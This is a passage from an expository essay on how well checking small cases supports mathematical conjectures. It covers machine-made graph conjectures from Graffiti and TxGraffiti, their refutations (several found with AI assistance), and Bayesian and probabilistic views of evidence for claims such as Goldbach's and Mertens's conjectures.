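The original Graffiti list went through a similar test three decades earlier. By the early 1990s it had more than 700 conjectures. Brewster, Dinneen and Faber (1995), in *A computational attack on the conjectures of Graffiti*, tested about 200 of them on every graph with ten or fewer vertices, more than 12 million in all, and found counterexamples to 44.

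Eleven of the 44 false conjectures failed for only one graph. For six of these, it was K2, the graph with two vertices and one edge, which was not in Graffiti's database. Restricting those six to graphs with at least three vertices would remove every counterexample the test found. Other conjectures failed far more often. Conjecture 726, which compares the independence number with a quantity computed from the graph's eigenvalues, failed for about 1.7 million graphs, or one in seven. A random sample of 15 of the 12 million graphs would include a counterexample about 90% of the time, yet the conjecture held for every graph in Graffiti's database.

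Brewster and colleagues had expected that conjectures with very few counterexamples might be true apart from those exceptions. But for four of these conjectures, a pattern in the small counterexamples led to an infinite family of counterexamples. Conjecture 581, about trees, fails for only six trees with up to ten vertices, but one can keep enlarging the failing trees to get infinitely many more counterexamples.

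This test could refute a conjecture but never confirm one, so at least 22% of those 200 are false. It would also miss any counterexample with more than ten vertices, and some are much larger. Conjecture 284, which stood for about 30 years, sets an upper limit on the smallest *dual degree* in a graph, where the dual degree of a vertex is the average number of neighbours that its neighbours have. Kalak reports in *Grok 4.5 helps disprove 30-year-old mathematical conjecture* that an AI agent running xAI's Grok 4.5 refuted it in less than ten minutes in July 2026. The counterexample was the Hoffman–Singleton graph, which graph theorists have known since 1960. It has 50 vertices with seven neighbours each, so every dual degree is 7, which is above the conjecture's limit for that graph.

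The Hoffman–Singleton graph has no cycles shorter than five, yet any vertex can be reached from any other in at most two steps. Each vertex has seven neighbours, each of which has six others, which accounts for all 1 + 7 + 42 = 50 vertices. According to *Hoffman-Singleton graph*, a reference page at Eindhoven University of Technology, the only other known graphs of this kind are the pentagon and the ten-vertex Petersen graph, and any further one would need 3,250 vertices. Someone who searched every graph of 11 vertices, then 12, and so on would go through 39 sizes without finding one, whereas trying a list of famous graphs takes seconds.

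### Two conjectures from one list

DeLaViña's public list of Graffiti.pc conjectures, *Written on the Wall II*, includes two that show how little the original evidence helps to tell true conjectures from false ones. Both use ℓ(v), the largest number of neighbours of a vertex v that have no edges between them.

Number 194 is about *Hamiltonian paths*, routes along the edges that visit every vertex exactly once. It claims that a connected graph has one whenever its independence number α is at most 1 plus the average of ℓ(v). Beeley (2026), in *Lean-Certified Infinite Counterexamples to Written on the Wall II Conjecture 194*, gives a counterexample with 18 vertices:

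- Eleven vertices are all joined to one another.
- Four more are joined to all eleven but not to each other.
- Three more hang from three of those four, one each, by a single edge.

Here α is 4. The value of ℓ is 4 for each of the eleven, 2 for the three vertices with a leaf attached, and 1 for the remaining four. The average over all 18 vertices is (44 + 6 + 4)/18 = 3, so the condition holds with equality. But a path can visit a vertex with a single neighbour only at its start or end, and this graph has three such vertices, so it has no Hamiltonian path.

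The next conjecture on the list, number 195, is the same statement with the average of ℓ(v) replaced by the *connectivity*, the smallest number of vertices whose removal disconnects the graph. Václav Chvátal and Paul Erdős proved that version in 1972. Dead ends like the three hanging vertices keep the connectivity low, but the average can still be high, because enlarging the block of eleven raises it without removing the dead ends. Beeley, who used OpenAI's Codex, extended the example to an infinite family in which every vertex can have as many neighbours as one likes, and a single Lean theorem covers the whole family.

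Number 141, from 2005, turned out to be true. A set of vertices *induces* a tree if the edges between them form a tree. According to the conjecture, every connected graph has such a set with at least ⌊g/2⌋ − 1 + ℓ vertices, where g is the length of the shortest cycle, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and ℓ is the largest value of ℓ(v). When g is 5 or less, this bound is at most ℓ + 1, and some vertex has ℓ neighbours with no edges between them, so together they induce a star with ℓ + 1 vertices. When g is 6 or more, the graph has no triangles. *Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees* proves that every connected triangle-free graph with a cycle has an induced tree with at least Δ + g − 3 vertices, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours of any vertex. Since ℓ is at most Δ, this is larger than the conjectured bound.

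That argument is about a page long. Its author found it with help from GPT Pro and Codex, 21 years after Graffiti.pc made the conjecture. Both entries had passed Graffiti.pc's tests and were open until the summer of 2026.

### The zero-forcing conjecture

TxGraffiti's best-known failure concerns the *zero forcing number* of a graph, Z. Some vertices of the graph start blue and the rest start white. Whenever a blue vertex has exactly one white neighbour, that neighbour turns blue, and this repeats until nothing more can change. Z is the smallest number of starting blue vertices that can turn the whole graph blue. For a path, one blue vertex at an end is enough, so Z = 1. In the complete graph K4, a blue vertex can turn a neighbour blue only when its other two neighbours are already blue, so Z = 3. The idea comes from linear algebra, and engineers use a related one to decide where to put monitors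 in an electrical grid.

In 2017 TxGraffiti proposed that in every connected graph where no vertex has more than three neighbours, except K4,

Z ≤ α + 1.

K4 has to be an exception because its α is 1. TxGraffiti found the bound by running linear programs on cubic graphs, where every vertex has exactly three neighbours, and the bound consistently ranked high by touch number. It held for every graph that Davila and colleagues had, and in 2025 they chose it as one of the four most enduring of the program's hundreds of conjectures.

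Davila and Michael Henning had also proved the conjecture for cubic graphs in which no vertex has three neighbours with no edges between them. Schuerger, Warnberg and Young (2024), in *Zero Forcing and Vertex Independence Number on Cubic and Subcubic Graphs*, found infinitely many cubic graphs with Z = α + 1, so no smaller bound could hold. They also proved the slightly weaker bound Z ≤ α + 2 for almost all cubic graphs, meaning that the share of graphs that satisfy it approaches 100% as the number of vertices grows. When the number of vertices is not a multiple of 4, their argument gives the conjectured bound for almost all cubic graphs.

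In July 2026 the conjecture turned out to be false. Fischer (2026), in *A counterexample to the zero forcing versus independence conjecture*, describes two counterexamples, which Fischer found with the help of Claude Opus 5. The smaller one has 24 vertices and is easy to build:

1. Draw a triangle, and call its three vertices the corners.
2. Join a new vertex, a *stem*, to each corner.
3. Join each stem to one vertex of each of two further triangles, so that there are six outer triangles in all.

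The independence number is 9. An independent set can contain at most one vertex from each of the six outer triangles and at most one from each of the three corner–stem pairs. The three stems and a suitable vertex from each outer triangle form an independent set of this size.

The zero forcing number is 11, which can be explained by following the colouring through one *branch*, a stem with its two outer triangles. Each outer triangle has two tips, which are not joined to the stem. If both tips start white, neither can turn blue, because their only other neighbour is the triangle's third vertex, which always has two white neighbours. Each outer triangle therefore needs a blue tip at the start. These two blue tips cannot colour the branch by themselves, because each has two white neighbours. A third blue vertex in one of the outer triangles fills that triangle and turns the stem blue. The colouring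 then stops, because the stem has two white neighbours, the corner and the third vertex of the other outer triangle.

With three blue vertices in each branch, nine in total, all three corners are still white. A tenth blue vertex can finish one branch and turn its corner blue, but that corner has two white neighbours, the other corners, so it can't turn either of them blue. An eleventh does the same in a second branch. The third corner is then the first corner's only white neighbour, so it turns blue and lets the last branch finish. So Z = 11, which is α + 2.

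Each branch therefore adds 3 to both Z and α, while the central triangle adds 2 to Z and nothing to α, so Z = 11 and α = 9.

The outer triangles' tips have only two neighbours, so this graph isn't cubic. It refutes the conjecture in Davila and colleagues' text, which covers every graph with at most three neighbours per vertex, but not the Lean version in their appendix, which covers only cubic graphs. Fischer's second counterexample replaces each outer triangle with a five-vertex piece. It is cubic, with 36 vertices, α = 15 and Z = 17, so it refutes both versions. Fischer ruled out all but 3,112,960 of the possible starting sets with up to 16 vertices by an argument like the one about the tips, and a computer checked that none of the remaining sets works.

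Random testing would almost certainly have missed Fischer's counterexamples. There are roughly 10¹⁶ connected cubic graphs with 36 vertices, too many to enumerate. Both of Fischer's graphs also contain nine *bridges*, single edges whose removal disconnects the graph, and large random cubic graphs almost never contain one. Schuerger and colleagues also proved that, at half of the possible sizes, the share of counterexamples among cubic graphs shrinks towards zero as the graphs grow. The first knot conjecture similarly failed on knots that random diagrams rarely produce, those with many twists in a row. Fischer has since proposed a repaired conjecture for cubic graphs without bridges.

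### The other three enduring conjectures

By the end of November 2026, three of the four conjectures that Davila and colleagues had published in July 2025 had failed as stated.

| Year | Conjecture | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | α ≥ (a + R)/Δ for connected graphs | False for K2, proved for all larger connected graphs |
| 2017 | Z ≤ α + 1 if no vertex has more than three neighbours | False for a graph with 24 vertices |
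| 2020 | i ≤ μ* for regular graphs | Open |
| 2023 | μ* ≤ H for connected graphs | False for a graph with nine vertices |

In the 2016 conjecture, a is the annihilation number and R is the *residue*. To compute R, one lists how many neighbours each vertex has, removes the largest number, d, and subtracts 1 from each of the next d largest. One repeats this until only zeros are left, and R is the number of zeros. For K2, all the quantities equal 1, so the conjecture would require 1 to be at least 2. The graph that refuted six Graffiti conjectures in the 1990s had earlier been a counterexample for another program.

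Gupta (2026) proved in *An annihilation-number Caro-Wei bound* that the independence number α is at least (a + R)/Δ for all connected graphs with at least three vertices. When Δ is at least 3, a ≤ (Δ + 1)α/2 ≤ (Δ − 1)α. Since R ≤ α was already known, it follows that a + R ≤ Δα. But Gupta also showed that (a + R)/Δ never exceeds R for these graphs, so the new bound can improve on α ≥ R only for paths and cycles, whose independence numbers are already known exactly.

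The 2023 conjecture, μ* ≤ H, failed more seriously. A *matching* is a set of edges that share no vertices, and μ* is the size of the smallest matching to which no edge can be added. H is the *harmonic index*, the sum of 2/(d + d′) over all edges, where d and d′ are the numbers of neighbours at the two ends. The inequality held for all 335 graphs in TxGraffiti's table, but in 2026 Bıyıkoğlu disproved it by showing that μ* can be any number of times larger than H.

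Gupta (2026), in *Sharp bounds between the saturation number and the harmonic index*, then looked for the smallest counterexamples. All 12,112 connected graphs with two to eight vertices satisfy the inequality, but exactly eight of the 261,080 with nine vertices violate it. The simplest of these is four triangles that share one vertex. A matching to which no edge can be added must include at least one end of each triangle's outer edge. This takes four edges, so μ* = 4. The eight edges at the shared vertex contribute 1/5 each to H and the four outer edges 1/2 each, so H = 3.6. This graph, known as a "friendship graph", is a textbook example, but it cannot have been among the 335.

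All eight of those graphs have a vertex with five or more neighbours. Gupta found no counterexample with at most four neighbours per vertex on up to 11 vertices, and conjectured that none exists. Zabrzeski proved this on November 27 in *The saturation number is at most the harmonic index in subquartic graphs* (2026). The proof gives each edge of a smallest maximal matching a weight of 1, spreads the weight over the whole graph and shows that the total is at most H. An edge can receive more weight than its term in H, so the proof checks all the edges that join the same two matching edges as a group. The limit of four cannot be raised, because a star with five arms of two edges each has μ* = 5 and H = 100/21, about 4.76.

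The 2020 conjecture compares μ* with i, the size of the smallest independent set to which no vertex can be added. *Domination versus edge domination in regular graphs of degree at least seven* (2026) reports that it is still open for regular graphs with three or more neighbours per vertex, and that it would imply another open conjecture about such graphs. Other TxGraffiti conjectures have failed. One was that Z of each power of a graph is at most one less than twice Z of the previous power, where the kth power joins all vertices up to k steps apart. *The Zero Forcing Number of Graph Powers* (2026) refutes this with a graph made of two parallel paths. Its Z is 2, so the conjecture allows at most 3 for its square. But every vertex in the square has at least five neighbours, and a blue vertex can turn a neighbour blue only when all its other neighbours are already blue. The first vertex to do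 so must therefore start blue along with at least four of its neighbours, so Z is at least 5.

Davila and colleagues chose these four conjectures because they had resisted both proof and refutation, so this sample doesn't show that three quarters of TxGraffiti's conjectures are false. The researchers also list nine others that mathematicians have proved. Conjectures with easy proofs or easy counterexamples are soon settled. Those that stay open for years are the hard ones, whether true or false, and they may not resemble the hundreds that a program produces.

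### Conjectures that people made

For comparison, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) introduces OpenConjecture, a dataset of human conjectures from recent mathematics preprints. Jenne and colleagues drew 200 papers at random, took one conjecture from each, and gave OpenAI models up to three attempts to settle it. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55, and left 75 unresolved. A new run of the same model then reviewed each answer and accepted 84%. No expert checked the results, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates of solved problems.

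Many of the counterexamples relied on how a conjecture was worded, such as the group with a single element or a graph with a single vertex. These refute the conjecture as written but probably not as intended. In the first two attempts, the reviewing model rated about 60% of the accepted counterexamples as "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. Proofs became more common relative to counterexamples as the problems got harder. The first two attempts produced 64 counterexamples and 44 proofs, while the third, with a stronger model, produced six counterexamples and 11 proofs. Some of the proofs were also less new than they looked, because a later preprint had already settled the conjecture or because it followed easily from known results.

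In a much larger collection, by contrast, more problems turned out true than false. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined mathematics preprints from March to August 2026 whose authors reported a substantial contribution from AI. The preprints dealt with 717 named open problems. Going by the preprints' own descriptions, 329 of the problems turned out true and 181 false.

| Collection | True | False | Undecided | Basis |
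|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti, about 200 tested (1995) | – | 44 | about 156 | All graphs with up to ten vertices |
| Graffiti3Bench-330 | 17 | 110 | 203 | Lean for 42, computation for 85 |
| OpenConjecture sample of 200 | 55 | 70 | 75 | The models' proposals, before review |
| 717 problems in AI-assisted papers | 329 | 181 | 207 | The authors' descriptions |

Among the settled cases, 13% came out true for Graffiti3Bench-330, 44% for the OpenConjecture sample (counting every proposed answer, accepted or not) and 65% for the AI-assisted papers. These figures measure different things, so ranking them doesn't show that machines make worse conjectures than people.

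Jin and colleagues studied papers, and an attempt that settles nothing rarely becomes a paper, so hard problems are missing from their collection unless someone made progress on them. The OpenConjecture sample avoids this by drawing papers at random, but its conjectures vary widely in how much work people had put into them. Jenne and colleagues point out that authors sometimes publish a conjecture they have hardly tried to prove, because they expect others to make progress on it. By contrast, the programs behind Graffiti3Bench-330 had already tested every conjecture against a table.

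A program can also lower the failure rate of its published conjectures by searching longer for counterexamples before publishing, without guessing any better. In one run, Pastorek's AutoGraphForge threw out nearly a third of its candidates. That run would have looked much worse if the program had published them all and left others to refute them.

Finally, each count gives every refutation the same weight. The single edge that refuted the 2016 TxGraffiti conjecture counts as much as Fischer's 24-vertex graph, although the edge required only a small change to the conjecture's wording, while Fischer's graph showed that the bound itself was wrong. Leaving out the six Graffiti conjectures that failed only for K2 would reduce the 1995 total from 44 to 38. The corresponding correction to the OpenConjecture sample could be much larger, but it depends on what 70 sets of authors meant their conjectures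 to say.

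## How much confidence a checked range earns

In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), published four years before Haselgrove disproved the Pólya conjecture about prime factors, Pólya defended learning from cases. He wrote of a theorem he had checked in several instances that "we gathered strong inductive evidence for it", and that without such confidence hardly anyone would have the courage to attempt a difficult proof. Baker, in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), quotes this passage alongside a similar argument by the philosopher James Franklin from 1987. Franklin observed that anyone can produce conjectures, but mathematicians must choose which ones to spend months on. Calling some choices better than others means admitting that evidence can favour an unproved statement.

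Their argument does not establish how much of that evidence comes from the checked cases. A mathematician may choose a conjecture because a familiar method might prove it, or because much else would follow from it. Checking a few cases is also worthwhile because it quickly removes the worst conjectures, but this tells us little about how many of the remaining ones are true.

### A sample of small numbers

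Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, rejected this kind of evidence in 1884. In physics, he wrote, one place or moment is as good as another, so an experiment done here is evidence about what happens elsewhere. But in arithmetic, "position in the number series is not a matter of indifference". Some numbers are even, some are square, and what holds for one is not evidence about the next. On its own, this objection is weak, because ravens and rocks vary too, and scientists handle that variety by sampling widely.

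Baker (2007), in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, argued that number theory cannot have wide samples. Every number anyone will ever check is *minute*, Baker's term for a number we can write in ordinary notation with exponents, but without exponents on exponents. A number's size affects its properties. For example, no number between 200 and 300 has more than eight prime factors, and primes become rarer as numbers get larger. The sample is therefore biased, and it is also an infinitely small part of the whole. Baker concluded that checked cases give no support to a general statement about numbers.

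Sean Walsh and Daniel Waxman replied that physical samples have a similar bias, since every raven anyone has seen lived near us in space and time. Baker answered that we have no reason to think being near us changes how ravens look, whereas we know that a number's size affects its properties.

Baker's one example of a conjecture that might hold for all minute numbers and then fail was Gauss's inequality between π(x) and li(x). William D'Alessandro pointed out that the known failure near 10³¹⁶ occurs at a minute number. The upper bound for the first failure of the Mertens conjecture, a power of 10 with a 19-digit exponent, is also minute. This is a bigger problem for the definition than for the worry behind it, because 10³¹⁶ is easy to write but still far beyond any case-by-case check.

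By 2024 Baker had changed position. Baker still holds that small numbers are a biased sample, but now thinks that the bias makes them a harder test. If a thousand professional athletes fail to exceed a claimed upper limit on human strength, that is better evidence for the limit than the failure of a thousand people picked at random, because athletes are unusually strong. Small numbers are a similarly hard test because they include the smallest example of almost every important property and many rare combinations, and general statements often fail at such places. For example, 2 is the only even prime, and 144 is the largest square in the Fibonacci sequence.

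Machine-made conjectures partly support this. The graph with two vertices and one edge refuted six Graffiti conjectures and a TxGraffiti conjecture. But extreme small cases mainly catch statements with a missing condition. They could not have refuted the bunkbed conjecture, which fails only when a graph is large enough to contain the right structure. Baker concedes that some claims get riskier as the numbers grow, and gives as an example the claim that no number is a sum of two positive cubes in three different ways, which first fails at 87,539,319. So before we count small cases as a severe test, we need some idea of where the statement would fail if it were false.

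Baker also points out that mathematicians rarely sample far from the start, even when they easily could. There are exceptions, such as a team in the 1990s that tested Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, on stretches of 100 million or a billion consecutive numbers at sizes up to 10³⁰⁰.

### Putting numbers on it

The dispute becomes clearer as a calculation. Let p be the probability, before any checking, that a statement is true. A true statement passes every check. Let S(N) be the probability that a false one has no counterexample up to N. If the statement passes every check up to N, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is true:

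p/(p + (1 − p) × S(N)).

The check multiplies the odds that the statement is false by S(N). The number of cases affects these odds only through S(N).

In this example, p = 0.5 and the check runs up to a billion. If a false statement's earliest failure is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) up to 10⁴⁰⁰, the check covers 9 of the 400 ranges. S is then 391/400 = 0.9775, and the probability that the statement is true rises from 50% to 50.6%. If the ranges stop at 10¹² instead, the check covers 9 of 12, S is 0.25 and the probability rises to 80%. The table adds two assumptions under which the earliest failure has no upper limit but becomes gradually less likely at larger numbers.

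| Where false statements first fail | S(10⁹) | Probability of truth after 10⁹ | After 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on a log scale up to 10⁴⁰⁰ | 0.9775 | 50.6% | 51.2% |
| A tenth of the remaining ones in each tenfold range | 0.387 | 72.1% | 86.9% |
| Evenly on a log scale up to 10¹² | 0.25 | 80% | 100% |
| Half of the remaining ones in each tenfold range | 0.002 | 99.8% | 99.9996% |

The evidence is the same in all four rows, but the resulting probability ranges from about 50% to near certainty. Under the first assumption, we would have to check up to about 10³⁷⁹ to reach 95%. Even 10⁴⁰⁰ may be too low a ceiling for the first failure. If we spread the probability of the first failure evenly on a log scale up to the known upper bound for the Mertens conjecture, checking every number to 10¹⁶ adds less than one part in 10¹⁸ to the probability that the conjecture is true.

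An estimate of S based on how far each known false conjecture held before failing will be too small, because it leaves out false conjectures that still look true because their first counterexample is out of reach. The resulting confidence will be too high, and there is no obvious way to tell by how much.

### Why the early cases can matter most and still settle little

Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, writes the probability of a general statement as a product: the probability that it holds for the first number, times the probability that it holds for the second given that it held for the first, and so on forever. If the doubt about each number stayed above some fixed level, the product would be zero, and no finite check could raise it. Anyone who gives the statement a positive probability must therefore think that the doubt per number shrinks towards zero,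 which seems to favour small cases.

In one of Paseau's examples, the first number has a 79% chance of satisfying the statement, the second 93%, the third 97%, and so on, so the probability that every number satisfies it is 71%. Ten successful checks raise this to more than 99.999%. The example shows that larger numbers are not always better evidence. Paseau compares the idea that they are to objecting to a vaccine trial on young children by demanding the oldest volunteers possible. He thinks the most defensible sceptic would ask only for a variety of ages.

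Even when the doubt per case shrinks, most of the doubt can lie beyond the checked range. In the first row of the table above, the doubt per case shrinks, and the earliest failure is about 30 times more likely to be in the first billion numbers than in the second billion. Yet the first billion account for only 2.25% of the total doubt. Each later number is very unlikely to be the earliest failure, but there are 391 more tenfold ranges of them. Paseau's argument shows that almost all the doubt lies below some number, but not that anyone can check that far.

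### Laplace's rule of succession

One popular shortcut is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which does not account for where failures lie. It gives the probability of another success after n successes in n trials as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After a billion agreeing cases, the rule gives about one chance in a billion that the next case fails, which is easily mistaken for the chance that the law is false.

The rule assumes that every case is an independent trial with the same unknown success rate r, and that before the first trial every value of r from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n successes in a row, the probability that the next m cases all succeed is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a billion successes, the probability that every case up to ten billion succeeds is only about 10%, and the probability that all numbers do is zero. It was zero from the start, because the rule assigns probability zero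 to r being exactly 1. The probability that the next case fails does shrink, as Paseau requires, but roughly like 1/n, so the sum of these probabilities is infinite.

Laplace's rule can be badly misleading, as it is for Goldbach's conjecture. By 1998 the conjecture had been checked up to 10¹⁴ without a counterexample. The rule would then have given it about a 1 in 40,000 chance of holding up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and it has since been verified to that bound.

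Harold Jeffreys' remedy was to give the exact law its own share of the prior probability, say one half. The rule then corresponds to S(N) = 1/(N + 1), and a billion cases raise the probability of the law to 99.9999999%. That is too confident, because it assumes that counterexamples occur at random at a steady rate, so that a false law with any sizeable failure rate would soon produce one. The counterexamples to Pólya's claim come in a cluster near 906 million, with none between 2 and the start of the cluster, which doesn't fit a steady rate.

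### Tossing coins for the Möbius function

A model of why a pattern holds can sometimes show where failures are likely to lie, which checking more cases cannot do. The Mertens function M(x) is a running total of Möbius values, each of which is 1, −1 or 0. We can model each 1 or −1 as the toss of a fair coin. About 61% of the values (a share of 6/π²) are not 0, so in this model M(x) behaves like the sum of about 0.61x tosses.

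By the *law of the iterated logarithm*, with probability 1, the total of n tosses keeps returning to sizes close to √(2n ln ln n), in both directions, and exceeds that size by any fixed percentage only finitely often. Replacing n with 0.61x gives about 1.10 × √(x ln ln x). Since ln ln x has no upper limit, the coin-toss total must break Mertens's limit of √x infinitely often, so the model predicts failure however many agreeing cases the table contains.

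Odlyzko and te Riele recall in *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* (1985) that Mertens, whose only evidence was a table of 10,000 values he had computed, called the limit "very probable". They also recall that von Sterneck called a limit half as large "extremely probable" after computing five million values. Both limits were wrong, and the coin model would have been a reason to doubt them.

The coin-toss model correctly implies that Mertens's conjecture is false, but it gives a very poor estimate of when the conjecture fails. Under the model, M(x) has a typical size of about 0.78√x, so at a randomly chosen large x it is outside Mertens's limit about one time in five. A real series of coin tosses would almost certainly have broken the limit long before 10¹⁶, while M(x) has stayed within 0.571√x throughout the checked range from x = 33 on. Odlyzko and te Riele call a conjecture that I. J.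 Good and R. F. Churchhouse based on such randomness "quite questionable", since the zeros of the zeta function determine M(x).

Most experts doubted Mertens's limit for a different reason. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that the limit would force the imaginary parts γ of the zeros to satisfy infinitely many equations with whole-number coefficients, and nobody could think of a reason for such equations. Paul Bateman and colleagues later proved that the coefficients could be kept to 0, 1 and −1, with at most a single 2 or −2. They looked for such equations among the first few zeros and found none. For years before the disproof, the theoretical case against the limit had outweighed billions of agreeing values.

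### Goldbach's conjecture

The same kind of reasoning strongly supports Goldbach's conjecture. Goldbach suggested it to Euler in 1742, and Euler replied that he was certain of it but could not prove it. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014), in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*, checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸. It is still open, as Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh (November 2026) acknowledge in *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture*. The argument they then offer does not settle it, because it treats approximate equalities between counts as exact.

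In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed modelling the primes as a random set that contains each number n with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. There are about n/2 ways to split an even number n into two parts. If both parts are prime with probability of roughly 1/(ln n)², we expect about n/(2(ln n)²) successful splits. The probability that none succeeds is then about

e^(−n/(2(ln n)²)).

At n = 100 this probability is 9%. Adding it up over all even numbers from 4 onwards gives about 15 expected exceptions, nearly all of them below 300, where there are in fact none. The numbers up to 10,000 can be checked by hand, and beyond them the expected number of exceptions is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. *Violation Probability of Goldbach Conjecture and Generalization to Prime-like Distributions* (2025) does a similar sum for the untested numbers beyond 4 × 10¹⁸ and finds that the probability of an exception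 is below e^(−10¹⁵), a decimal that begins with more than 400 trillion zeros.

So in this model S(N) drops sharply almost at once. Larger even numbers generally have more chances to be a sum of two primes, so the cases most likely to fail come first. Paseau notes that Legendre's conjecture, that there is always a prime between consecutive squares, is similar because the expected number of such primes also grows.

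Nobody's doubt should be as small as e^(−10¹⁵), because that figure assumes the model is correct. Someone who allows one chance in a thousand that the primes have some hidden structure that matters here is left with a doubt of up to one in a thousand, and checking more even numbers will do little to reduce it. It is more useful to test the model by counting the ways each even number splits into two primes and comparing the totals with the model's predictions. Only confirming that each number has a split can't test the model in this way.

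| Even number | Splits into two primes | Cramér's model | Hardy and Littlewood's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 127 | 59 | 104 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,402 | 2,620 | 4,610 |
| 100,000,000 | 291,400 | 147,000 | 259,000 |

Cramér's model underestimates the count by about half. *An elementary heuristic for Hardy-Littlewood extended Goldbach's conjecture* (2015) explains that this simple model cannot reproduce the count that G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood predicted in the 1920s. Their formula accounts for divisibility. When n is a multiple of 3, two of every three splits avoid multiples of 3, because if one part is not a multiple of 3, the other isn't either. When n is not a multiple of 3, only one in three splits avoids them. Multiples of 6 therefore tend to have about twice as many splits into primes as neighbouring even numbers. The formula multiplies together a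 correction like this for every prime. Most of the remaining gap comes from using ln n for both parts, even though smaller numbers are more often prime, and it shrinks slowly as n grows.

### Where the random model breaks down

Cramér's model also wrongly implies that every large odd number is a sum of two primes. It ignores that primes above 2 are odd, so it predicts as many such sums for odd numbers as for even ones. But one of the two primes would have to be 2, so an odd n works only if n − 2 is prime. The number 27 fails because 25 is not prime, and nearly all large odd numbers fail for the same reason. Although the expected number of exceptions was tiny here too, there are infinitely many.

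Trust in such a calculation should therefore depend on whether any structure makes the supposedly independent chances fail together, not on the size of the exponent. Hardy and Littlewood's corrections account for divisibility by each prime, and nobody has found another structure that would affect Goldbach's conjecture.

Primes also depart from Cramér's model in subtler ways. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that the number of primes in certain short intervals keeps differing from the model's prediction by a fixed percentage. A comment under the LessWrong post *The Goldbach conjecture is probably correct* lists other departures, such as the slight excess of primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4 and unexpected patterns in the gaps between consecutive primes. These would matter for a conjecture that holds by a narrow margin. But an even number near 4 × 10¹⁸ should have more than 10¹⁵ splits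 into primes, so an error of a few percent, or even a factor of ten, makes no difference to whether Goldbach's conjecture holds there.

*Violation Probability of Goldbach Conjecture* also reports an experiment on how much the conjecture depends on the exact primes. After each prime was shifted at random by 1 up or down, every even number up to 200 million was still a sum of two members of the new set. If the conjecture held only because of a delicate property of the primes, the shifts should have made it fail. The result fits the idea that the conjecture holds because there are plenty of primes and no obstacle to combining them.

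### Evidence that is not another case

Mathematicians have also proved weaker versions of the conjecture, which limit how it could fail. Chen Jingrun proved that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. *The exceptional set of the Goldbach problem* (2026) describes work on how many exceptions there can be. Mathematicians have long known that the share of even numbers that are exceptions shrinks to zero, and *The Goldbach exceptional set* (2026) gives an exponent of 7/12, meaning at most about X^(7/12) exceptions up to X. For X = 10²⁴, that is around 10¹⁴ (times an unspecified constant) among 5 × 10²³ even numbers. Hardy and Littlewood showed in 1924 that the generalized Riemann hypothesis would lower the exponent to just above ½, and Alpöge's release of November 2026 proves that hypothesis. Neither exponent rules out infinitely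 many exceptions.

A checked range can become part of a proof when a theorem covers all larger numbers. The *ternary* Goldbach conjecture says that every odd number from 7 on is a sum of three primes. Ivan Vinogradov proved in the 1930s that this is true from some point on. An early value for that point was 3 to the power 3¹⁵, a number of 6.8 million digits, far too large for any computer to check every case below it. Harald Helfgott's proof of 2013 lowered it to 10²⁷. Helfgott and David Platt had already used the check of even numbers to 4 × 10¹⁸ to verify every odd number from 7 up to about 8.875 × 10³⁰, so every case was covered. A theorem of this kind makes S(N) exactly zero once N reaches the point where the theorem begins to apply.

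A proved consequence of a conjecture is usually weaker evidence for it. In September 2026 the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported, in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破！*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture, with the proof checked in Lean. The result is that every even number above 2 is a sum of two positive whole numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Goldbach's conjecture implies this because primes have one prime factor. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel had proved it only for large enough even numbers, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

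The proof is an achievement, but it should hardly change anyone's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture. A true consequence supports a conjecture to the extent that it would have been surprising if the conjecture were false. About half of all numbers have an odd number of prime factors, so even without Goldbach's conjecture one would expect any even number of moderate size to be the sum of two such numbers in many ways. Mertens's limit has a far more striking consequence, the Riemann hypothesis, which is widely believed to be true even though the limit is false.

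Failed attempts at refutation fit into the same formula, with S as the probability that the search would miss a counterexample to a false statement. The bunkbed search described earlier could not have detected a violation as small as 10⁻⁴⁷, so S was close to 1 and the search's failure to find a counterexample was almost no evidence for the conjecture. If a search refutes nine in ten false statements, S is 0.1, and a failed search raises the probability that a statement is true from 50% to 91%. Researchers can measure S for known kinds of failure by running the search on statements that have already been refuted, without giving it the counterexamples, but this doesn't measure S for kinds of failure that nobody has seen.

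The other unknown is p, which for conjectures that programs produce by the thousand is the share of candidates that are true. In the AutoGraphForge run that began with 3,959 candidates, testing refuted 1,249, so at most 68% of the candidates were true. If half of the candidates were true, then 73% of the 2,710 survivors are true. If only 30% were true, then 44% of the survivors are. Both cases fit the observed number of refutations, because a weaker search of a list with more false candidates could have refuted the same number.

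## What this means for AI claims in the empirical sciences

Frege thought that confirming cases are better evidence in physics than in arithmetic, because in physics one place or moment is as good as another. AI systems now generalize from measurements of brain tissue, solar cells and stars as well as from tables of mathematical graphs, and not every lesson from mathematics applies to claims based on measurements.

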